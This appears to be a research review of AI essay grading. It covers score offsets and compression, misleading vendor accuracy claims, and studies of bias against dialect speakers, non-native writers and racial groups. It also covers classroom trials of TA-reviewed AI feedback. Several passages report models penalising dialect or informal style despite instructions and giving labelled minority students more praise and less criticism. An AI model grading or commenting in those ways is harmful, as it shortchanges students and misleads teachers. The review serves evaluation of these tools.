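The number of essays needed depends on the size of the offset. Kucia and colleagues drew repeated random samples of increasing size, starting at five essays, and recorded the size at which they could be statistically confident that the offset was not zero. Five essays were enough for Llama's grammar scores. For its overall scores on the American students' essays, where the offset was only 0.05 points, they needed between 515 and 1,460 essays. An offset that small doesn't need correcting, so the large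 sample sizes are less of a concern.

Measuring an offset takes more essays than showing that it exists. Going by the published grammar figures, an estimate from five essays would be uncertain by roughly three quarters of a point either way, and one from 30 essays by less than a quarter of a point. Thirty essays is a whole class in many schools, so the correction saves a teacher little time on a single class. It makes more sense for a department that gives the same assignment to several classes.

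Corsi and colleagues tried the method on their university assignments, estimating each model's offset from the 153 assignments they had set aside for choosing prompts. Claude's marks were too low, and adding 3.9 marks to each raised its QWK on the other assignments from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. GPT-5.4 improved slightly, and Gemini, which had little offset, did not reliably improve. Most of the error remained because it did not come from a consistent offset.

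Bunching is much harder to undo, because stretching the marks away from the average until they are as spread out as the human ones also multiplies the mistakes. At the three universities, this meant multiplying each mark's distance from the average by between 1.4 and 2.1. If the model put an assignment three marks too high, a stretch of 2 would make it six marks too high. For Claude, stretching raised QWK further, to 0.49, but the average error went back up to 7.6 marks, worse than with no correction. A school that judged the result by QWK would think it had improved, even though the typical student's mark was further from the one a lecturer would give.

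An offset is also specific to one model, one prompt and one kind of student. In the Estonian study, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored year 9 essays 1.11 points too low and year 12 essays 1.73 points too high. A school that added the year 9 correction of 1.11 points to every year 12 score would have made those scores less accurate. Vendors can change the model behind a product without telling users, so Corsi and colleagues advise checking again whenever the model changes and monitoring it in between.

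A teacher is unlikely to notice a consistent offset in an AI's scores without a sample of independently marked essays. GPT-4.1's total for the year 12 essays was 4.68 points too high out of 27. This is a large error, but it is only about half a point on each of the nine criteria. A teacher looking at one essay would see a 2 where they might have given a 1, or a 3 where they might have given a 2, and two experienced assessors often differ by that much. The error shows only across many essays, where the AI's scores are nearly always higher than the teacher's.

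### Testing a claim of "within one point"

A company that sells an AI grader might claim that it comes within one point of teachers' scores on 90% of essays, a measure called adjacent agreement. Whether that is impressive depends first on the scale. On a 27-point scale it would be remarkable, since the best model in the Estonian study was off by 2.66 points on average. On the 0-to-3 scale that Estonian assessors use for each criterion, a grader that gave every essay a 2 would be within one point except when the assessor gave a 0.

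How often a grader comes within one point of the human score also depends on how spread out the scores are. In the American collection that Kucia and colleagues used, human scores ran from 1 to 6 with a standard deviation of about one point. If such scores follow a bell curve centred on a whole number, a grader that gives every essay that number will be within one point on about 86% of essays. The vendor's 90% is barely better than this and well short of the 97% or more that trained human raters reach.

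The figure also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. A grader that scored every essay one point too low would reach 100%, so the claim means little without the mean difference.

The vendor's method could also have raised the number. If the teachers saw the AI's score before choosing their own, anchoring would have pulled their scores toward it. If the vendor tried many prompts and reported the best one on the same essays, the figure would be too high. Corsi and colleagues avoided this by choosing their prompts on one set of assignments and testing them on another. If the essays came from a public collection, the results may not apply to a particular school, as the differences between the three British universities suggest.

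A school can ask the vendor for the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the mean difference and a table of how many essays received each score from the AI and from the teachers. It can also ask which model produced the results, when, and for which students. If the vendor can't supply these, the school can find most of them by having two teachers mark 30 of its own essays without seeing the AI's scores. Comparing the two teachers' scores shows how much of the disagreement with the AI is ordinary difference between markers.

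## Tests for bias against dialect speakers and non-native writers

If an AI grader scores some students' essays a full point too low and others' accurately, adding the same correction to every score won't fix the problem. Researchers look for such differences in two ways. In a group comparison, they run real essays that people have already scored through the AI grader and check whether the gap between AI and human scores is larger for some groups of students. In a matched-text test, they give the AI grader two versions of the same piece of writing that differ only in style or in what the prompt says about the writer, and compare the results.

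Group comparisons use real student writing, but when the AI and the human raters disagree about a group, the scores alone can't show which is wrong. A matched-text test doesn't need a correct score, because it compares the AI's scores on two versions of the same text. However, researchers usually create one of the versions, and real students may not write that way.

### Asian American students and GPT-4o

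In 2024 Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of Educational Testing Service (ETS) had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6 using the same scoring guide. Neither the raters nor GPT-4o had information on the students' race. Johnson and Zhang shared their unpublished draft with the journalist Jill Barshay, who described it in a Hechinger Report column that FutureEd reprinted as *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*.

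GPT-4o scored every group lower than the raters did, averaging 2.8 against their 3.7. The gap was about 0.9 points for White, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 for Asian American students, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the raters. Johnson and Zhang judged the extra gap, roughly a quarter of a point, too large to ignore, but they could not explain it. Barshay suggests that it may arise because GPT-4o rarely gives top scores. It gave three essays a 6, while the raters gave 732 essays that score, and Asian American students, the strongest writers in the sample, received the most 6s from the raters.

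The averages fit that explanation. The raters' average for Asian American students was 0.6 points above their average for the whole sample, and GPT-4o's was 0.4 points above. A grader would produce these figures if it squeezed all scores together, turning each extra point from the raters into two thirds of a point, even if it treated Asian American students like anyone else who wrote as well. Corsi and colleagues found much stronger squeezing at three British universities. Asian American students lose part of their lead over the average whatever the cause, but if the cause is squeezing, the remedy is to get the model to use the whole scale.

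Giving the model example essays may reduce this bias. Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o none. In a similar test, reported in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, The Learning Agency gave ChatGPT a sample essay for each score. The differences between groups were minimal, apart from a moderate one between Black and Asian students, and English learners fared no differently from other students. The two tests may have differed in other ways, so the examples may not explain the different results.

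Some older scoring engines erred in the opposite direction. ETS's e-rater tended to score test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than people did, according to a 2012 study that FutureEd describes. Some of them may have memorised well-structured paragraphs that human raters could see were off topic. A system from a 2021 competition, which used the language model BERT, also scored Asian Americans' reading answers higher than people did. A school therefore can't assume that a new model will have the same bias as the last one, or even one in the same direction.

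### Why the gap doesn't show who is wrong

Comparing students whose essays earned the same human score is one way to test whether squeezing explains a gap. Kwako and Ormerod (2024) did this in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* with XLNet, an older language model. They trained it on scored essays from PERSUADE, the public collection that Johnson and Zhang also used, and tested it on 10,356 others. Among students with the same human score, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than white students. It scored English learners 0.10 standard deviations lower than other students, but that estimate was too uncertain to establish a real difference.

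These gaps are small and favor the groups that also averaged higher in the human scores, girls over boys and white students over Black students. Random error in the human scores could produce the same pattern. Among essays that human raters scored 4, those from a group that averages 3 are more likely to have had a generous rater than those from a group that averages 5. An unbiased AI grader would therefore tend to score the lower-averaging group's essays slightly lower.

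Kwako and Ormerod also point out that the human scores may be biased, in which case XLNet could be fairer than the raters even though it widens the gaps between groups. They could settle this only with a set of questions known to be fair to everyone, and no public collection includes one.

Their data also cast some doubt on squeezing as the full explanation for GPT-4o's scores. Squeezing alone should have lowered white students' scores more than Black students', because white students had the higher average. Barshay reports a loss of about 0.9 points for both groups. The gap between the groups' human scores may be too small for a difference in losses to show after rounding, or something besides squeezing may also have affected the scores.

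### English learners and first languages

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, compared writers by their first language. The essays came from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, with 1,100 from each of 11 language groups. Gayed scored them with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, after training it further on 480 other scored essays. The model put 78% of the TOEFL essays in the same low, medium or high band as ETS raters had.

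Within each band, the model scored essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. A third of a point can change a student's band. Of the essays that ETS raters had placed in the high band, the model agreed on 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

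Gayed checked whether the extra training caused this, and it seems not to have. The training set held almost as many essays by Spanish speakers as by Korean speakers, yet the model scored the Spanish speakers generously and the Korean speakers harshly. One remaining explanation is that the model may react to features of East Asian writers' English that don't matter to the rubric. The other is that the German speakers' high-band essays may really have been better than the Japanese speakers', since each band covers a range of scores.

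Gayed's tables give some support to the explanation that the language groups' essays differ in quality. Across the 11 languages, a group's share of high-band essays has a correlation of 0.94 with how generously the model scored that group within each band. This would be expected if the groups that did better overall also wrote better essays within each band, but it would also happen if the ETS raters and the model shared a preference for European styles of writing. The raters' original scores, which the public collection leaves out, would help to show whether the model ranked essays within a band differently from the raters.

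A model might also treat non-native writers differently because it can tell that they are non-native. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested this with GPT-4o on 5,592 PERSUADE essays. In one session they asked it to guess whether the writer was a native English speaker, with "uncertain" as an option, and in a separate session they asked it to score the essay. GPT-4o nearly always guessed, and it was right 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the topic. It rarely guessed the writer's gender.

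Because 90% of the students were native speakers, answering "native" every time would have been right more often than GPT-4o on five of the six topics. The exception was distance learning, the topic two thirds of the non-native students wrote about. Kwako and Ormerod's XLNet also identified English learners well on that topic and poorly on the others, so something about those essays or students probably explains the difference. Race seems harder to guess. At ETS, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) found in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* that GPT-4 and GPT-4o struggled to predict it from an essay.

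When GPT-4o guessed a student's language background correctly, its scoring errors were about 0.2 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it guessed wrongly or was uncertain, the two groups' errors were about the same size. The guess could not have influenced the score, because the two came from separate sessions. Essays with many non-native features are easier to identify and may also be harder to score. Gender made little difference to scores in this study. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study of GPT-4 that found no significant bias by gender or first language.

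### The same answer in different styles

Matched-text tests avoid most of these ambiguities. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote a good answer in standard academic English to each of 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times without changing its content, once with grammar and spelling errors, once in informal language, and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal maths answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

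Two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, scored every version on a scale of 1 to 10. Their instructions were to judge only whether the content was correct and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. Style made almost no difference to the programming scores. In mathematics, the only statistically significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for non-native phrasing. The essays lost points in every version, as this table of average changes shows.

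| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

Llama's penalty for informal language was also very consistent, with a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points, so nearly every essay lost close to two points. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models learned mainly from formal text and came to associate informal writing with poor quality. They also suggest that maths answers escape the penalty because the model can check them, while grading an essay depends more on general judgement.

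A real student might not face a penalty of 1.90. The researchers wrote all the essays and assigned the human scores themselves. No outside reader confirmed that an argument loses nothing when rewritten in slang, which is easier to believe of a calculation than of an essay. The models' scores also correlated at only about 0.3 with the human ones. This is partly because the human scores ran only from 7 to 10, and because each question had one human score for all its versions, so any style penalty lowered the correlation. Even so, models that track human judgement this weakly may not be good guides to how a better grader would behave. The matched comparison does show that these two models changed their scores when only the style changed, despite instructions not to.

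*Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) used 5,875 essays by students in grades 7 to 10. A program altered them in four ways: adding spelling errors, replacing English nouns with Spanish ones, replacing words with Spanish cognates such as "océano" for "ocean", and mixing the two languages into Spanglish. It altered 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the words eligible for each change. GPT-4o then scored the essays from 0 to 100, with instructions to judge content and ignore language errors.

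They also had GPT-4o score every original essay twice, so they could subtract the ordinary variation between runs. Scores fell by more than that variation would explain, and they fell further when the program changed more words. Spelling errors had the largest effect, partly because any word can be misspelled, while some other errors can occur only in nouns. The average shifts were generally small, and for the weakest quarter of essays, most of the changes did not lower the average score.

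The scores of those weak essays became erratic instead. After the program replaced 40% of the eligible words with cognates, one essay went from 45 to 0 and another from 15 to 60. These are among the most extreme cases, but they show that a small average change can hide large errors for individual bilingual students.

### African American English

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. "She be busy" means that she is busy all the time, while "she busy" means that she is busy now. Many speakers of other kinds of English don't hear this distinction, and a grader that doesn't account for it will treat correct sentences as mistakes.

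The most direct evidence on marking comes from mathematics. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, collected 394 answers from middle and high school students on a homework platform. Each contained one of four grammatical features common in the dialect, such as "be" for habitual actions or double negatives. The researchers copied each answer, changing only that feature to standard English, and GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4. The originals averaged 1.36 and the copies 1.39, a difference that chance could easily explain.

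This is reassuring only about individual features, because most of the copies still contained other dialect features or spelling mistakes. It is also hard to convert dialect without changing the meaning. One student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$", which in the dialect means that nobody can pay more than $12, but the "standard" copy said that anyone can.

Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the four features and told GPT-4o not to penalise them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the standard copies. The similar rise for the copies suggests the prompt mostly made GPT-4o more lenient in general. The new prompt also dropped a requirement that an answer include a complete explanation to earn the top score, which could account for much of the rise.

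For essays, the main evidence is a set of experiments summarised by Siedahmed and colleagues. Researchers produced versions of an essay with features of African American English and others with weak vocabulary and sentence structure. GPT-4 penalised the dialect, though slightly less than human markers did. Its feedback focused on the sentences with dialect features, and it often misidentified the parts of speech it was criticising. Describing the dialect in the prompt and telling GPT-4 to treat the essay as writing in the student's own voice reduced the problem but did not remove it.

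Studies outside grading make it plausible that AI graders penalize dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models preferred to continue African American English text in standard English, and grammar triggered this more strongly than other features. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models answered questions in African American English less accurately, with average drops of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities. But a model that answers questions in the dialect less accurately won't necessarily grade essays unfairly.

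There is little evidence on how dialect affects AI essay marking. It comes from altered versions of a single essay, a few hundred short maths answers, and inferences from other tasks. None of these experiments compared many real essays in African American English with faithful Standard English versions, and none covered other dialects such as Appalachian or Caribbean English. Most used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

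### When a language penalty is justified

A rubric can legitimately reward standard grammar and spelling. The TOEFL measures English, so a lower score for unidiomatic phrasing may be appropriate. On a history essay, that phrasing may be irrelevant unless the rubric covers it. Grading is unfair when a language feature lowers the scores for argument or evidence, which the rubric defines separately.

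Suppose a rubric gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for argument, evidence and conventions, and a teacher runs an essay and a corrected copy through the AI grader. If the original gets a 3 for conventions and the corrected copy gets a 5, while the other scores stay the same, the grader has followed the rubric. If the original also gets a 4 for argument and the corrected copy gets a 5, the grader has marked the student down twice for the same sentences. A model can score criteria separately to some extent, as Llama did with learners' grammar and cohesion in Kucia and colleagues' test.

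A teacher who sees only an overall score can't tell whether a penalty for language has also lowered the marks for other criteria. Telling the AI to ignore language isn't enough, since essay scores fell despite such an instruction in tests by Jadhav and colleagues and by Meng and colleagues. Separate scores for each criterion at least show where an essay lost points.

Before a school can judge an AI grader, it has to decide whether to count dialect as an error. One teacher may mark "they be similar" wrong because the rubric asks for standard English. Another may let students write in their own voice and need a grader that doesn't mark them down for it.

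### Labels, names and feedback

Some matched-text tests keep the essay the same and change what the prompt says about the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. They then repeated the request with one extra sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or a statement that the student was an English learner, had a learning disability, was female or was unmotivated. They looked for words that appeared significantly more often with one description than with another.

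When the prompt identified a student by race, language or disability, comments on the same essay often contained more praise and less substantive criticism, in language that assumed limited ability. This harm is less obvious than a low score, and a student may even enjoy the comments. But a student who gets no criticism of a weak argument has less to work with when revising it.

The findings on learning needs and motivation are firmer than those on race and sex. When Tan and colleagues analysed the two essay topics separately, 63% to 72% of the most distinctive words for achievement, learning needs and motivation were the same for both topics. For race and sex, only 24% to 38% were the same, although many of the other words were near-synonyms. The study didn't measure learning, so it doesn't show how much less the students would have learned.

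*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave different scores to identical writing depending on the student's stated race, social class and type of school. Hardy reports a small experiment in which a GPT model's feedback on a third-grade essay showed racial bias. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that gender cues within an essay changed the feedback, while the effect of stating the student's gender depended on the model. A model that has learned to ignore explicit statements about a student may therefore still respond to subtler cues.

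When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the changes in feedback were smaller and less consistent. The choice of cue also seems to matter in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in different ways, sometimes in opposite directions. It also describes a preregistered test, with an analysis plan fixed in advance, of applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

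A vendor who swaps names on essays and finds no difference has therefore tested only one cue, perhaps the least important one for marking. Teachers can avoid the problem with labels by leaving them out of the prompt. If they want comments in simpler English, for example, they can ask for that directly instead of using a label. Leaving out labels and names does not hide dialect or non-native phrasing, which are part of the essay.

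### Teachers' own bias

AI graders should be compared with real teachers, who may also be biased. Economists have long studied bias in teachers' grades, and *Discrimination in Grading?* (Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme, 2024) draws on many of their studies. Two of these used the matched-text method, giving teachers the same essays under different names. In Germany, Maresa Sprietsma found that essays received lower grades under Turkish names than under German ones. In the Netherlands, Reyn van Ewijk found no difference in grades, though the teachers had lower expectations of minority students.

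Bias can also favour a minority, as Ying Shi and Maria Zhu found in teachers' evaluations of Asian students. If an AI grader gave Asian students lower scores than their own teachers did, the teachers' generosity could explain part of the gap. Such bias can't explain the ETS result, because those raters did not know the students' race.

Siedahmed and colleagues summarise experiments in which human markers penalised features of African American English more heavily than bad writing. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white teachers, over-praised minority students' work and held back criticism for fear of appearing racist. The models' comments followed the same pattern, and Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit".

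An AI grader may still have the advantage of scoring an essay without knowing who wrote it, which the teacher usually knows. Seeing a fair AI score first might make a biased teacher's judgement fairer, although no published trial has yet reported whether AI support reduces name bias. There is less reason to expect it to reduce dialect bias, because the teacher and the AI grader read the same sentences and may mark down the same features.

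### Why a teacher reading one essay can't see it

A teacher who reviews one essay at a time is even less likely to notice a bias against one group than a constant offset in everyone's scores. To see the bias, the teacher would need to know how the same essay would have scored in another style, or how the AI has treated hundreds of other students. According to The Hechinger Report's account of Tan and colleagues' results, differences in any single piece of feedback might be hard to spot, although they were clear across hundreds of essays.

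Small biases in scores are also hard to detect. When scores are whole numbers, an average loss of a quarter of a point means that about one essay in four loses an extra point. Suppose the gap between AI and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference between two groups, a school would need about 160 essays from each group, all independently scored by humans. Few teachers have that many students in total, and a small school might never have enough from one language group.

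Rivedal's *Educators weigh promise, risks of AI scoring tools for writing* describes a survey of 738 educators in 32 states. Respondents often raised concerns about bias linked to students' home languages, but also expressed trust in the consistency of automated scoring. Consistent scoring can still be biased, since a grader can take the same two points off every informal essay.

A teacher's expertise in marking may even make this bias harder to catch. A teacher who thinks an essay full of non-standard grammar deserves a 3 will take a 3 from the AI as confirmation. If both marked down the argument because of the grammar, the teacher will see no sign of it on the screen. If a school adjusts the AI's scores to match the teacher's, as it might to correct a constant offset, it would build the teacher's bias into the adjustment.

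A department can avoid some of these problems by running its own matched-text test. A teacher picks ten essays with non-standard grammar, makes a copy of each with only the grammar corrected, and has the AI score both versions several times in separate chats, because scores vary from run to run. A rubric with separate criteria lets the teacher see whether the scores for argument and evidence change too. Ten essays would be plenty to detect a penalty as large as the two points Llama took off informal writing, but far too few to detect one of a quarter of a point.

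## Classroom trials of AI feedback that a teacher reviews

A department can check an AI grader's scores against its own teachers' scores, but it has no such standard for comments. Two good teachers will write different comments on the same essay. A comment can be wrong, for example if it says a claim has no evidence when the evidence is in the next paragraph. But most differences between comments are about which problem to raise and how to explain it. Trials of AI feedback therefore mainly measure what students do with the comments.

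### Revisions, later work and student ratings

The quickest way to measure the effect of feedback is to score the student's next draft. This needs a comparison group, because many students improve an essay just by working on it again. *Is AI feedback true but useless?*, a report by No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments, describes nearly 9,000 pupils aged 10 and 11 who redrafted a story after receiving a mix of human and AI feedback. Scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, and 64% of pupils improved. Every pupil got feedback, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from it.

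A student can fix an essay by following a hint without learning anything that helps with the next one. A later test or assignment is a better measure of learning than the revised essay, but one round of comments is a small part of a course, so its effect on later work is usually small and hard to detect.

Student ratings are the easiest evidence to collect. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) analyses 2,988 cases in which 283 Estonian undergraduates asked an AI tool for feedback on an essay and then rated the feedback. No teacher reviewed it. The students found it helpful more often than not, but about a tenth thought it unhelpful, and this became more common towards the end of the semester. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment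 in which students rated AI feedback as less credible than equivalent human feedback when they knew its source.

### Teaching assistants with AI suggestions at Michigan

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed trial of AI comments under human review. The trial ran in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan between January and April 2025, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants (TAs), who each marked one section. Students wrote two essays that applied economic ideas to real problems, such as a tax on farmers' water use. They submitted a first draft of each essay, received comments and then submitted a final draft, for a total of 1,366 submissions.

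The TAs worked in FeedbackWriter, which used GPT-4o. For each item on a detailed rubric, the model picked out the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the requirement, and drafted a comment. The comment was praise if the student had met the requirement and a hint, often phrased as a question, if not. The TA could reverse the model's judgement, insert its comment, edit it, use a stock comment from earlier semesters, write a new one or ignore the item. The comment boxes started empty, so no AI text reached a student unless a TA put it there.

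Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the TAs and their sections to work with or without AI suggestions on the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. TAs without suggestions had the same rubric, the same stock comments and nearly the same screen. The table shows the average results.

| | With AI suggestions | Without AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 47% | 50% |
| Final draft | 69% | 67% |
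| Improvement (percentage points) | 23 | 17 |
| Test after the final draft | 59% | 56% |

After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated that AI suggestions raised final-draft scores by 5 percentage points, or about two rubric items. They report an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. That seems high, because final-draft scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, which makes the gain about 0.3 standard deviations and would move the student to about the 62nd percentile. Lu and colleagues may have used the smaller spread that remains after the statistical adjustments.

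The scoring may also favour the AI condition. The TAs' marks differed a lot between TAs, so Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o score every draft with the same procedure that FeedbackWriter used to make its suggestions. A student who followed a suggestion was therefore fixing something the scorer had found missing, even if the scorer was wrong. An expert who marked 60 of the essays agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of the rubric judgements. That supports the scores in general, but it doesn't show whether the errors affected both conditions equally. Human scorers who didn't know which students had received AI-assisted comments could settle this.

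The trial is also less precise than its number of students suggests. Whole sections received one condition or the other, so the comparison depends on 11 TAs on two occasions.

The trial found no effect on its test of learning, an optional extra-credit quiz that students took the day after the final draft was due. After adjusting for other differences between students, Lu and colleagues found almost identical scores in the two conditions. They suggest that one revision gives a student too little practice on each idea to change a test score. Michigan Engineering's account of the trial, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*, nevertheless describes the approach as a way to improve learning outcomes.

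TAs also spent about as long on each essay with the suggestions as without them, although one told the researchers that the work was "much quicker with the AI". They wrote an average of 286 words of comments per essay with the suggestions, compared with 157 without.

### Why using more suggestions may not have caused the gains

Lu and colleagues also found that students scored higher on their final drafts when their TAs had inserted more of the AI's critical comments, which point out something missing from the essay. Each additional comment was associated with a final-draft score about half a percentage point higher. A typical first draft received three or four of these comments, which corresponds to a difference of about two points.

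This finding is a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial. Lu and colleagues randomised which TAs saw suggestions, but the TAs decided how many to use on each essay. A TA might insert more comments when an essay has several gaps that are easy to fix, or when the student seems likely to act on them, and those essays might have improved more anyway. Adjusting for the first-draft score removes only the differences that the score captures. Another possible explanation is that an inserted critical comment usually pointed the student to an item that GPT-4o had marked as missing, and GPT-4o then scored the revision.

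The statistical evidence is also modest. The researchers tested four kinds of comment, and only the AI's critical comments had a detectable relationship with the final draft (p = 0.027). Testing four relationships raises the chance of finding one by luck, and a standard correction for this would require a p-value below 0.0125.

A researcher could test the effect directly by showing TAs a random selection of the suggestions for each essay. Without such a test, the result is a poor reason to tell TAs to accept more suggestions.

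### Drafts that appear after grading

The Michigan TAs had to give feedback, but in many courses it is optional and busy graders often skip it. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI drafts would change that in a semester-long trial with 11 TAs and 88 students. The trial took place in a machine-learning course at a private American university in autumn 2025 and covered written answers to homework questions, not essays.

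A TA first graded an answer and marked it as graded. For a random half of the students on each question, a comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini then appeared, and the TA could send it, edit it or ignore it. The course's instructors wanted TAs to grade first so that they would not lean on the AI. This order keeps the draft from influencing the grade, which FeedbackWriter's design did not do.

The drafts raised the share of answers that received any comment by 10.8 percentage points, from about 22% to about 32%. They also added an average of 10.6 seconds to the time a TA spent on each answer after grading it. This came to about four hours over the whole semester, shared among 11 people, which is a small amount of extra work for the added comments.

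Students rated the comments almost the same with AI drafts (3.48 out of 5) as without them (3.47). Three experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which had come from a TA with an AI draft. They preferred the AI-assisted comment in 65 pairs and the other in 4, and had no preference in 36. Most preferences were mild, and the usual reason was that the AI-assisted comment was more specific. The experts compared only answers that had received a comment, so their judgements don't show whether the extra comments were worth writing.

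TAs used the drafts less later in the semester. When they commented on an answer that came with a draft, they used the draft 60% of the time on the first homework, 78% on the second, 43% on the third and 34% on the fourth. One TA said they had stopped reading the drafts near the end of the semester to get the grading done. TAs also commented less often in both groups over the semester, but the gap between the groups remained.

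Mahinpei and colleagues compared the drafts with no draft at all, so a simple reminder or a stock template might have had some of the same effect. The on-screen message also differed between the two conditions, and some TAs saved useful drafts and reused them on other students' answers. The researchers did not measure whether students learned more.

In 3.9% of cases, TAs said they would have given a lower grade after seeing the draft. Several described the drafts as a check on their own marking, for example when the AI caught an error they had missed in a long answer. Nobody tested whether the lower grades would have been right, but these comments suggest that AI drafts can help reviewers as well as mislead them.

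### AI comments in place of human ones

An older trial tested AI comments that a person checked only lightly. In *Man vs Machine*, Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov (2024) randomly assigned each of 110 economics undergraduates at the University of London to receive feedback from a human, ChatGPT 3.5 or ChatGPT 4 throughout a course whose assignments built on one another. Neither the students nor the lecturers who graded the next assignment knew where the feedback came from.

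Among students who had opened their previous feedback, those with comments from ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.26 standard deviations lower on the next assignment than those with human comments, a weakly significant difference. Among all students, the gap was slightly smaller and not significant. Students with ChatGPT 4 feedback did about as well as those with human feedback, but the trial was too small to show that the two were equally good, since the full-group estimate is uncertain by roughly 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. Non-white students seemed to do worse with AI feedback.

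Both models are now obsolete, and newer ones would probably write better comments. But students opened their feedback only 70% of the time across all the assignments, which limits what better comments can achieve, whether a teacher or an AI writes them.

*Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) reports a 2019 trial in Brazil, before modern language models, that tested what human graders add to automated feedback. The researchers randomly divided 178 public schools with about 19,000 students into three groups. One group used software that scored practice essays and chose comments from a database. Another used the same software, but hired graders sent their own scores and comments about three days later. The third had neither the software nor the graders.

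In Ferman and colleagues' trial in Brazil, essay scores rose by about 0.09 standard deviations both with software alone and with software plus human graders. The graders made no detectable difference to scores, although students were more likely to find the comments very useful when people had written some of them. The trial is weaker evidence against human review than it looks, because the graders wrote separate comments and did not correct the software's. J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil* also reports that classroom teachers in both groups discussed about 35% more essays individually with students. The researchers could not tell whether the software was effective on its own or whether the teachers made up for what it lacked.

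The hired graders also seem to have eased teachers' workloads by taking over some of the marking. With the extra graders, 9% of teachers felt their time was very insufficient, compared with 23% in schools without the software. With the software alone, the share was about the same as without it.

### The trial in which motivation fell

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth) describes a ten-week trial in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a private chain of middle and high schools in Turkey. The researchers randomly chose which teachers got access to an AI assistant adapted to the national curriculum. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, according to Kirschner in *Efficient ≠ Good*. Students became less motivated after their teachers received it, Barshay reported in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (July 2026).

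Students' intrinsic motivation, meaning how enjoyable, interesting and important they found their classes, fell by 0.11 standard deviations compared with the control group. Average scores on external exams did not change. Exam results and confidence fell among students whose teachers' classes had done worse before the trial.

This trial has little to do with feedback. Most of the teachers used the assistant for lecture material, syllabuses and exercises, and the published results don't separate out any use for comments. The control group could also use other AI tools, so the trial compares a customised assistant with whatever teachers chose for themselves. It is not good evidence that AI comments demotivate students.

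Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft and weaker ones use it unchanged, which would explain why only the weaker teachers' students did worse. The researchers did not observe lessons or examine the AI-written materials, so this is a guess. The same pattern would be worrying for feedback, because the teachers who most need a check on their work would be the least likely to check the AI's.

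### How much reviewers changed

In the Michigan trial, TAs reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements about whether an essay met a rubric item. They inserted 3,141 AI comments and 1,348 stock comments, and later edited 806 (18%) of them. Some edits added a clue or pointed to a particular passage, and others shortened the comment or replaced several small comments with one about a larger misunderstanding. One student called two products "substitutes" when the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's comment was too general to reveal the problem, so the TA added a question about what kind of substitutes they were.

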